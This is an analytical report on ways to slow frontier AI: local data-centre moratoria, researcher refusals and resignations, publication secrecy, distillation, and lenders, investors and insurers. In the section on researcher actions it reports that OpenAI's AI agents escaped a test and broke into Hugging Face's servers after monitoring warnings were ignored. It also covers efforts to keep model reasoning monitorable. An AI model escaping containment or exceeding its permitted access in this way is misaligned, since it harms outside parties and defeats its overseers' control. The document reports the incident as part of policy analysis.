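| April to June | TechSpot | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July to September | McLaren | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |
| July to September | Heatmap News | Not given | About $130 billion | Cancelled |
| January to September | Heatmap News | Not given | At least $260 billion | Cancelled |

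The 16 projects Relae counted are more than double the seven it counted a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, while developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap News considers its own total an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. It also found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled.

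Construction still reached a record. *CBRE* (2026), Data Center Frontier's article on a survey by the property firm CBRE, puts capacity in the main markets at 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% of it vacant. The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI during the year. Patrizio (2026) warned in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that up to half of the year's planned capacity could be late. Shortages of power and equipment also delay projects.

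The Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts, more than four times CBRE's figure for existing capacity in the main markets. Developers are unlikely to build all 49.8 gigawatts, since they often request connections at several sites and keep only the best one.

Dollar values are also hard to convert into computing power, because announcements are often unclear about whether the price includes chips. $260 billion would buy 6.5 gigawatts at an illustrative $40 billion per gigawatt with chips, or about 22 gigawatts at $12 billion per gigawatt for the buildings and power equipment alone.

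A rough calculation suggests that the cancellations have delayed AI development by months rather than years. If companies would have spent the full $260 billion for the cancelled projects in 2026, on top of their $800 billion, they lost about a quarter of their intended spending. The world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, so losing a quarter of it would delay growth by 12 × ln(1,060/800) / ln 3.3, or 2.8 months. Adjusting for the 40% of projects with no disclosed price raises the delay to 4.4 months. Both figures are too high if developers would have spread the spending over several years or if they moved their projects elsewhere. They could be too low if the announced sums exclude the chips.

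### Where the projects go

A developer that loses one site can try the next county, so some local governments act in advance. According to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026), Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, paused development because developers had approached nearby towns. Boise temporarily banned very large data centres when it had no applications for them. As more places do this, developers have fewer alternatives nearby.

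Evidence that data-centre construction moves between regions is stronger than evidence that moratoria cause the moves. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in data-centre construction in the first half of 2026, and CBRE's survey lists local approvals, power and fibre as constraints. Loudoun County's pause came later, so it can't explain the change. The number of cancelled projects doesn't show whether moratoria move construction either, because a developer may have replaced a cancelled project with one in another state.

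Developers could move abroad, but doing so on a large scale would be difficult. American companies could quickly rent some of the Asian capacity that Chinese customers are losing. But most new AI chips go to the United States, and other countries would need years to build enough sites to house a large share of them. Planetizen reported that some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives want a national moratorium. A moratorium would stop developers from moving between states, but it would make foreign sites much more attractive.

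### Which work does a moratorium slow?

Officials can find a large data centre and measure the power it draws, but control over permits is spread across many governments. A council can stop a single data centre, but slowing the whole industry would take similar decisions by hundreds of councils and states. Aton points out that this also makes lobbying harder for the companies, which have to approach each government separately.

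A construction rule such as New York's 50-megawatt limit does a poor job of separating dangerous work from harmless work. It covers large sites that store photographs or serve hospital records, but a company could open a site just below the limit with nearly 40,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could perform 10^25 operations in about a week, enough to bring a model under the EU's extra duties. The limit does cover the largest training sites, which draw several times as much power.

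Frontier AI companies may also be the last to be affected by a shortage of data-centre space. The main markets have almost no vacant space, so any cut in new construction raises rents, and these companies can outbid universities, small businesses and probably most other AI developers. They could then keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the world's computing power, much as AI companies have done with memory chips.

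A moratorium on data centre construction takes effect slowly. Companies already have permits for most of the buildings they will open in the next year or so, so a typical pause in 2026 would mainly reduce capacity in 2028 or later. Until then, operators can replace old chips in existing buildings with new ones that do more calculation per megawatt. If the most dangerous period of AI development comes before 2028, a moratorium would do little to slow development during that period.

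### When the opponents get what they want

Most opponents have practical complaints that developers can settle. Hinojosa, for example, wants developers to use union labour, prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water, give up subsidies and stop using non-disclosure agreements. None of these demands concerns what an AI model can do. A company that brings its own power plant and recycles its water could meet most of them and still build a training site of any size.

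People who want slower AI development could reply that a three-month delay is just as useful to safety researchers if a dispute over a river caused it. But the delay also affects those researchers' access to chips, and companies can continue their research in the buildings they already have. Nobody in this coalition plans the delay around AI risk, so it could end when the utility agrees on a new tariff, even if that happens just as models become most dangerous.

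Safety advocates could still help residents win conditions that outlast the dispute. If they argued about water while caring mainly about superintelligence, residents and officials would probably find out and might trust them less. It would be more honest to support the local demands they agree with and state their own separately.

### The case against moratoria

The industry argues that moratoria drive away investment and tax revenue and may help China catch up. Construction unions often side with the industry, because a large site can employ thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other workers for several years. Supporters of a pause answer that few of those jobs remain after the building opens. Hinojosa's demand for union labour suggests a compromise in which unions accept a short pause in return for better terms on later projects.

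Competition with China is a stronger argument against a long national moratorium, which could make American companies lose their lead, than against a local one. A county that turns away a project has almost no effect on that competition if the developer builds it elsewhere. President Trump has called opposition to data centres "a China PR thing", but experts who spoke to the fact-checking site PolitiFact considered that exaggerated, according to a headline that Data Center Watch cites.

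The federal government has few direct ways to overrule a local council, because land use is mainly a matter for the states. In July 2025, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres and open federal land to them. A December 2025 order proposed a federal law to override many state rules on AI, but the proposal excluded most state rules on data-centre infrastructure. State legislatures have more power over councils, since they can usually forbid cities and counties to impose moratoria. A company that wants to end local bans may therefore do better to lobby state legislatures than the federal government.

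### Permits as a source of information

Permits may be more useful for finding out what companies are building than for slowing them down. Developers often use shell companies and vague descriptions to hide their projects. Jackson and Bernard cite a guide from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, that warns officials to look for phrases such as "light industrial" and "technology park". Some states have begun to restrict the non-disclosure agreements that keep local officials quiet, and Texas threatened to report developers to the police if they refused to disclose their water use.

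The Texas audit collected information from more than 430 projects in about three months. Any international chip registry would take far longer to start work. The audit's questions covered power, water, taxes and ownership. A state could also ask how many AI chips a site will hold, who its largest customers are and whether any of them will use the site to train frontier models. Inspectors could later compare the answers with the site's electricity use.

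A state law would be a safer legal basis for such questions than a zoning rule. A town council can ask about noise and traffic, but a court may reject conditions unrelated to a project's local effects. Developers may not know their customers when they apply, and customers change, so the state would have to require regular updates. It would also have to decide who may see the answers. Public Citizen, one of the groups that exposed the gaps in the Texas pause, complained that the environmental agency resumed issuing permits before communities had seen the audit's results.

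## Researchers and the methods they publish

If a council delays a new data centre, a company can still improve its methods in the ones it already has, provided it employs researchers who know how. Researchers choose their employer and have some say over what they work on and whom they tell about it. Governments and funders can influence these choices, but researchers have the most direct control over them.

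### How many people can advance the frontier?

Nobody publishes a count of frontier researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose staff numbers only occasionally, so Epoch AI estimates current figures from reports that may be months old. *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026*, a recruiter's guide that cites CNBC, puts OpenAI at 4,500 employees, with plans to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. It puts Anthropic at 3,000 to 5,000 in May 2026, up from 240 in early 2023.

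Many of these people work in sales, law or product support. If a fifth to a third of all employees do research, the two companies together have roughly 1,500 to 4,300 researchers. Those fractions are guesses, but they suggest the world's frontier researchers number in the thousands. Job advertisements don't narrow the range much because, as Epoch AI points out, one listing for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none.

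The group that decides what goes into the next model is probably much smaller. Meta has offered top researchers pay packages worth at least $100 million to leave its rivals. At the November rental price of $7.19 an hour per chip, that would rent about 1,600 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year. Such packages are usually paid largely in shares over several years, and Meta may be paying partly to weaken a competitor. Even so, a company would be unlikely to pay that much for someone it could easily replace.

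There are few public records of researchers changing employers. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) lists 33 moves by 31 people among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab between January 2025 and late August 2026. It includes only publicly reported moves, so the true number is certainly higher. Newer companies struggle to hire senior people. Reflection AI has about 320 employees, but FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, could identify only a few senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind among them. FutureSearch cites contracts that stop people from joining a competitor for 6 to 12 months. California courts don't enforce such contracts, so they matter more in places like London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

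### Refusing to do certain work

In 2018, Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019 and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors took over, and the Defense Department kept expanding Maven. Google dropped its promise in February 2025. The protest changed what one company did for several years, but probably had little effect on what the military could do.

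Refusal by a minority of researchers would slow a company even less. Suppose a tenth of them stop work. If compute has a two-thirds weight in research and the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 1, research output falls by about 3.5%. A company that doubles its staff every year would replace them in less than two months. The new hires would know less, and the loss would be greater if those who refused were among the few researchers that rivals pay $100 million to hire.

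A refusal is stronger when a whole field joins it. One of Grace's examples is the moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Leading biologists called for it in 1974. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety guidelines the next year, and the US National Institutes of Health then made its own guidelines a condition of funding. Frontier AI researchers have no common funder that could enforce a similar agreement, and the first company to break it would gain an advantage.

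### Threatening to leave together

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within a week, and most of the board members who had dismissed him left.

The 2023 campaign by OpenAI employees to reinstate Sam Altman succeeded faster than any other staff action at a frontier company, but it undermined oversight. The board's job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits, and the employees forced it to reverse its decision to fire him. They also had money at stake, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

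Employees who wanted a pause would find it harder to repeat this. Microsoft could credibly offer to hire everyone because it had the chips and wanted the work to continue. No rival has a reason to make such an offer to people who want to slow down. These employees would need nearly all their colleagues to join them, and enough savings to make their threat to leave believable.

### Public statements and resignations in 2026

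*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest staff action since then, asked for much less. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI may soon automate AI research, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. The statement appeared in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

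Signing carried little risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed it. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the statement the same day, arguing that preaching doom and centralising control was the greater danger. Some critics suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules in their own favour.

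The signatories addressed the government rather than their employers, and they didn't threaten to stop work. At OpenAI, 394 people signed, which is fewer than one in eleven employees if the company had at least 4,500. The statement may still be useful if AI development is a stag hunt, as Carlsmith suggests. A government that had assumed every American company wanted to race now has evidence that some of the companies' leaders would accept a coordinated slowdown.

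In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry after three years of pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote in a series of posts that drew 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building AI.

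Coxon's resignation had more effect in Congress than inside the company. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI, including some Republicans, called for new rules. Senator Ted Cruz pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was preparing with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", so the resignation didn't lead to the bill, though it may have made the bill more urgent.

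### Warnings inside the company

Employees can see dangers that outsiders can't, but managers may ignore their warnings. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October, citing the New York Times. Constantin (2026) summarises the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. If the account is accurate, OpenAI put its schedule ahead of a warning that could have helped prevent the break-in.

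The lawmakers wrote because OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about why. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes OpenAI as saying the three committed a "breach of trust" and "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. It reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had disappearing messages on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs.

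The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' written reasoning readable, so people can monitor it for signs of bad behaviour. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. When she later opened a sensitive message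 by accident, she reported it within minutes.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing useful safety work, especially if, as the three say, OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation. Disappearing messages are consistent with either a leak or ordinary caution about privacy. It would help to know which rule each person broke, whether it existed at the time, and whether OpenAI has punished other employees for the same thing. The lawmakers asked several of these questions and gave the company until 13 November to answer.

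Losing three people barely reduces how much research OpenAI can do. The larger danger, which the three fear, is that their former colleagues will stop talking to outside evaluators. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups, and to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Written rules would take the company little effort and would also protect it from real leaks.

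A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 protects certain employees of frontier AI companies who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it, but it doesn't clearly protect someone who discusses a technical problem with a non-profit. Legislators could extend the protection to cover disclosures to approved evaluators such as METR, and require the evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential.

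### Moving into safety research

A researcher can also stay in the industry and switch to safety work. If the company hires a replacement, it gains a safety researcher without slowing its other work. The move is therefore a way to steer development but does little to slow it.

Safety researchers also depend on their employer for chips. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get compute. He joined Anthropic, where safety research continued on that company's chips.

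Frontier companies also recruit safety researchers from the organisations that are supposed to check them. OpenAI recruited Wang, who had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A funder who wants independent checks may need to pay to keep such people as well as to train new ones.

### Visas and travel

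Governments can influence where researchers work much more easily than how many there are. MacroPolo, a US think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China, but 42% worked in the United States and only 28% in China. Many frontier researchers no longer publish and the figures are old, but they show how much American AI research has depended on immigration.

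If the United States refuses a researcher a visa, a company in another country can hire them. In September 2025, the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. A company that makes nine-figure job offers can easily afford the fee, but it is a serious expense for a university or a small safety group, so it most affects the people most likely to do independent research.

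Travel restrictions can keep knowledge in a country. The press reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. Such restrictions may prevent some leaks and departures, but they also reduce the contact between Chinese and American researchers that any agreement on safety would require.

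### Should cautious researchers leave?

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to work at frontier companies. The case for leaving is simplest for someone who makes models more capable. They speed up the work directly, may come to share the company's outlook, and improve its reputation. The usual reply is that somebody less careful will take the job. If so, the company loses only the difference between the two people's work. But there are few senior researchers, and a replacement for one of them might be much worse or take a year to find.

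Grace lists the arguments for staying, though she considers many of the usual reasons for not slowing AI "at least somewhat wrong". Work on capabilities can teach skills useful for safety, and cautious employees can push a company towards safer choices. Criticism may also drive good people away from the most careful companies and leave the reckless ones unaffected.

The events of 2026 give some support to each side. Two employees stayed and correctly warned their managers, but nothing changed in time. Coxon left and reached far more people than most employees do, although audiences listened because he had just been an insider. Hubinger confirmed Coxon's criticism and kept his job, which suggests that Anthropic tolerated more open disagreement than many employers would. That tolerance may not last, and Hubinger's agreement didn't change the company's plan to keep building AI.

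Whether a researcher should resign probably depends on the job. A pre-training researcher's work makes models more powerful, while a safety researcher might notice that a model is dangerous. Coxon and Hubinger could therefore both have chosen well. Anyone who stays to have influence should be able to name something they have changed and decide in advance what would make them resign. Otherwise it is easy to keep postponing the decision, especially while unvested shares grow in value.

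Researchers who leave a company don't always slow development either. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety and how quickly to release frontier models (Axios, *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, 2025). They started another frontier company, which may have better safety practices but also adds to the competition.

### Publication and secrecy

Researchers spread their methods when they publish them or take them to a new employer. Frontier companies have cut back on publishing, mainly for commercial reasons. In June 2026, The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, was encouraging academics to publish openly instead of joining the large companies.

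Companies that keep their methods secret make rivals repeat experiments, including the failed ones. This probably delays rivals by less than the companies would like because, as Barnett's study of compute caps found, many useful methods take only a few chips to discover. In December 2026, open-weight models were still only about three months behind the leading companies' models, even though those companies published less. Open-weight developers may have caught up through distillation or their own discoveries, so the short lag doesn't show that secrecy had no effect.

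Secrecy also harms safety, because outside scientists can't check a method they haven't seen and regulators can't write rules for it. If a company adopted a design that made its models' reasoning unreadable, for example, the public might learn of it only from a leak. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni helped start a paper in which researchers from several companies urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable, and it had to be public to serve that purpose.

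A sensible policy could be for researchers to quickly publish ways to test and monitor models, but hold back methods that mostly make models more capable until somebody else publishes them. The boundary isn't clean, because research into how models work can also help improve them. Researchers would have to judge individual cases, and they would sometimes be wrong.

### How physicists withheld nuclear results

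The best-known precedent for withholding research dates from early 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilárd asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it reported that splitting a uranium atom releases several neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction plausible. Within days, two German physicists wrote to their army about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

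The second attempt worked better. In 1940, American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee that decided which ones to hold back. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so authors could still claim credit for their discoveries after the war. One secret result was that very pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, concluded that graphite wouldn't work and relied on heavy water, which was hard to obtain. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

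In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission. He concluded from this that the Americans must be building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

The physicists wanted to keep a weapon from Germany, and their own side built it as fast as possible. Their success is therefore evidence that secrecy can deny a technology to a rival, but not that it can slow a whole field. AI companies continue to race even though they already keep secrets from one another in much the same way.

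Secrets were also easier to keep in 1940. The committee needed only a few journals and laboratories to cooperate, and most of their scientists feared Hitler. AI researchers move between competing employers, can post papers online without a journal's approval, and disagree about whom to fear. The physicists also sold no product that outsiders could study, whereas anyone with an account can query a frontier model and learn from its answers.

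### Copying abilities from a model's answers

Distillation gets around secrecy because the copier needs only the model's answers, not the method behind them. Copiers throw out the bad answers and train their own model on the rest. Answers that show each step of the reasoning are especially useful because the copier's model can learn how to reach a result as well as the result itself.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, takes surprisingly little material. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude contained about 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, they came to 13 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, over a thousand times as many. A company copying a model this way still needs a capable model to train. Distillation passes on the abilities that the answers reveal but not the research skills needed to develop those abilities,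 so a company that relies on it will probably stay behind the leader.

Researchers who agree not to publish protect only part of what they know. Protecting the rest depends on how their company sells its model, for example whether it hides the model's detailed reasoning and closes accounts that send suspicious patterns of questions.

### What happens as AI takes over research?

Researchers have influence because companies need them, and AI may change that. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's top executives, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent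 gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements are hard to reconcile. AI's contribution may have grown in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been talking about better models, whereas the earlier report measured speed. The October report deserves more weight because it gives measurements, while an executive in an interview has a reason to make progress sound impressive. But the trend is clearly towards more automation. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an estimate that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling about every month. That rate can't continue for long, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year.

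A simple calculation shows how automation would weaken a threat to leave. Assume that each change that needs a human takes the same amount of human time as today, and that AI can do the others without limit:

| Share of changes that need a human | Staff needed to keep today's pace | Largest walkout that leaves today's pace intact |
|---|---|---|
| 88% (October 2026) | 100% | None |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
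| 25% | 28% | 72% |
| 10% | 11% | 89% |

At the last stage, a company could still work as fast as it does today after losing almost as large a share of its staff as threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023. Code changes are an imperfect proxy for research, since people may be needed to choose experiments for longer than they are needed to write code. A walkout would still hurt a company whose rivals kept their staff, because each remaining researcher would direct much more work. A few key people might even become more powerful for a time, but their influence would fall sharply once AI could replace them too.

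If AI agents run most experiments and write most of the code, fewer people will be in a position to notice a problem, and a company will find it easier to keep a dangerous project secret. The employees who warned OpenAI about its monitoring could do so because they knew how the tests worked. Researchers who want outside audits, whistleblower protection or an agreed limit on automated research therefore have good reason to demand these while their employers still need their work.

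## Investors, lenders, insurers and large customers

As AI takes over more of the research, AI companies may need fewer researchers, but they will still need enormous amounts of money. Those who supply it could withhold it or attach safety conditions. Many lenders became more cautious in 2026, but they were worried about repayment rather than safety. The clearest case of a funder or customer pressing an AI company over safety limits is the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic loosen its limits.

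### Who pays for AI?

Most of the spending goes through a few large technology companies. For 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Together they planned to spend up to $740 billion, mostly on data centres, chips and other equipment. SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned up to $88 billion more.

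These companies used to pay for such projects from their profits on advertising, software and online shopping. That is no longer enough. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion of cash while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, as Moltzen (2026) reports in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*. Of the five companies, only Microsoft earned more cash than it invested. The rest of the money comes from several kinds of outsiders:

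| Source of money | Example from 2026 | Who could attach conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Company cash | Amazon's $42.4 billion in one quarter | Directors and controlling shareholders |
| New shares | Meta's plan to raise $95 billion | Buyers, mainly before they buy |
| Debt | More than $680 billion issued by October | Bond funds, banks and private lenders |
| Leases and guarantees | More than $3 trillion promised by seven companies | Landlords, suppliers and their lenders |
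| Customers | Anthropic's $11.6 billion of revenue in one quarter | Large businesses and governments |

The figures for debt, leases and guarantees come from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By October, companies had issued about five times as much debt for advanced computing as in all of 2023. This borrowing made up 31% of bonds issued by highly rated non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Other estimates of AI debt are lower, partly because they use different definitions.

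Leases let a large company support a project without borrowing for it. A small developer may be unable to get a cheap loan on its own, but a bank will lend to it if Amazon has signed a long lease, because the rent will repay the loan. Seven large technology companies have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started yet. They have also promised more than $2 trillion through guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay for a service whether or not they use it. These are maximum sums spread over many years, so they aren't directly comparable with debt.

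Customers pay for only part of the investment in data centres. The research firm Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, but expects AI to bring in $3.6 trillion at most. Investors are covering the difference in the hope that AI will earn more than Gartner expects or that the profits will come later.

### Why lenders grew wary

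In February 2026, Federal Reserve staff were more concerned about share prices than about technology companies' debt, according to *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026). *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (Reuters, 2026) reported that by September, buyers were cautious about AI-related companies but competed for the bonds of banks and industrial firms.

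Weak borrowers got into trouble first. On 14 October, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell by more than 15%. Its bonds fell until their yield, the annual return to a buyer if the company repays them, passed 15%. The cost of insuring its debt implied a more than 50% chance of default within five years, according to the Chinese financial news report *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱* (龙玥, 2026). An analyst quoted in the report said that a company that borrows at 9% and earns 5% destroys value however large it grows.

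Stronger companies felt the change within weeks. OpenAI cut its target for a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing only about $11 billion, according to press reports collected in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026). The credit rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook on Meta to negative, citing the company's cash flow and uncertain spending plans. A large European bank had nearly reached its limit on lending to the sector. The year's construction delays added to the worry because unfinished data centres earn no rent.

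Companies with good credit could still borrow. SpaceX completed $40 billion of debt financing, and at the end of November highly rated American companies in general still paid less than one percentage point more than the US government to borrow, according to Brill's *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026). Brill manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, which may hold some of this debt. Money had become a bottleneck for CoreWeave and perhaps for OpenAI, but not yet for Amazon or Alphabet.

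### What would a partial boycott achieve?

The Federal Reserve puts public debt tied to advanced computing at $1.1 trillion. If investors who fear AI refused to lend, and the remaining lenders demanded two percentage points more interest, borrowers would pay an extra $20 billion a year on $1 trillion of debt. That is about 3% of the $740 billion that the four largest companies planned to spend.

If the companies cut their spending by the full $20 billion and computing power fell in proportion, the delay would be 12 × ln(740/720) / ln 3.3 = 0.28 months, or about eight days. The delay would be shorter in the first year, because companies would pay the premium only on new bonds.

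A minority of investors would also struggle to raise the premium by two points. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields on the safest data-centre bonds rose by about that much during 2026, from below 5% to nearly 7%. But that took a retreat by much of the market and a general rise in interest rates, with the yield on ten-year US government bonds passing 5.3% that autumn. When a few investors sell for ethical reasons, others can buy the same bonds for a slightly better return. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen found that ethical divestment from American companies changed the companies' cost of capital too little to affect what they built.

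The calculation assumes that companies can always borrow at some price, but analysts cited by Blakeley warn that data-centre bonds become much harder to sell as yields approach 8%. A boycott that pushed a borrower's yields past that level could stop a project completely. However, the borrowers closest to it are companies like CoreWeave, and if they fail, Amazon or Microsoft can take over their customers and perhaps their chips. A partial boycott would therefore probably concentrate AI development in the richest companies before it slowed frontier development much. It could matter more to a frontier company that has no rich parent and must keep raising money from outsiders.

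### Shareholders with few votes

Berk and van Binsbergen advise ethical investors to keep their shares and use their votes, but this won't achieve much at many AI companies. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it described a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold a single share through a company, and that share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders keep this control until fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days.

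This structure could help safety if public shareholders wanted faster growth than the trustees thought wise. But a pension fund worried about the pace of development can't outvote the founders, so it would have to persuade them or the trustees instead.

Founders also control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft and Amazon have more ordinary voting structures, so large investment funds could in principle win a vote there. But shareholder proposals in the United States are usually only advisory. In 2024, shareholders with 37.5% of the votes at Apple supported a request for a report on its use of AI. The proposal failed, and Apple could have ignored it even if it had passed.

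An investor has more power before handing over the money than after. A buyer of newly issued shares can ask for a seat on the board, a right to information or a veto over certain decisions. Even a large investment doesn't guarantee any of these. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022 and received non-voting shares.

### Safety conditions in loans

Lenders routinely set conditions that borrowers must meet. Brill reports that in AI deals they now want faster repayment, more collateral, stronger protections in leases, and completed buildings rather than construction sites. These conditions protect the lender's money and don't address what an AI model can do.

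Banks have used loans for social purposes in other industries. In 2003, ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social standards for financing large projects such as dams and mines, and many others joined later. Some companies pay a higher interest rate on their loans if they miss a target for cutting emissions. A lender could similarly charge an AI company a higher rate for releasing a model without an independent test.

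Lenders have difficulty setting rules for AI companies because the borrower is often another company. A bank may lend to a data center developer that leases its building to Oracle, which sells computing power to OpenAI. A rule about testing models would have to appear in the loan, the lease and the computing contract, and each company in the chain would have to enforce it on the next. The usual penalty for breaking a loan agreement is early repayment, which a bank may hesitate to demand if doing so could bankrupt the borrower.

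Conditions on the building would be easier to enforce. Lenders already send inspectors to check construction and equipment, so they could also require protection against the theft of model weights, or regular disclosure of the largest customers. They have a financial reason to do so, since a serious theft or accident could lead a government to close the site. A bank that imposed these conditions alone would risk losing the business to a competitor, but that risk is smaller when many banks are near their lending limits, as in autumn 2026.

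### Insurance

An insurer can refuse to cover a risk, charge more for it or require precautions. Insurers have used this power over technology before. In the 1890s, American fire insurers paid for tests of electrical equipment, and the laboratory that ran them became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety marks still appear on appliances.

With AI, insurers have so far relied more on exclusions. In late 2025, several American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A few specialist firms, however, sell cover to companies whose AI products pass an audit.

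An insurance exclusion for AI mostly affects the businesses that use it. A hospital that can't insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes may delay buying one or ask the developer to accept the risk. The developer can set aside money for ordinary claims, and exclusions matter only to the extent that courts would hold somebody liable. Insurers are also poorly suited to covering the worst risks. They set prices from past losses, which don't exist for an unprecedented catastrophe, and they couldn't pay claims after one that destroyed the insurance industry.

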